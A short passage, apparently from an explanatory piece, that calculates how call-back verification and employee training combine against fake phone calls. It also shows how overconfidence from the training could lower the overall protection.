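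The two defenses can be combined. If they work independently, together they stop about 76% of the fake calls over two years, so training employees to spot flaws is worth adding even though it soon stops only one fake in ten. But the training might make employees so confident they can hear a fake that they call back less often. If they called back 55% of the time instead of 70%, the two defenses together would stop about 65% of the fake calls, slightly fewer than calling back 70% of the time would stop alone.
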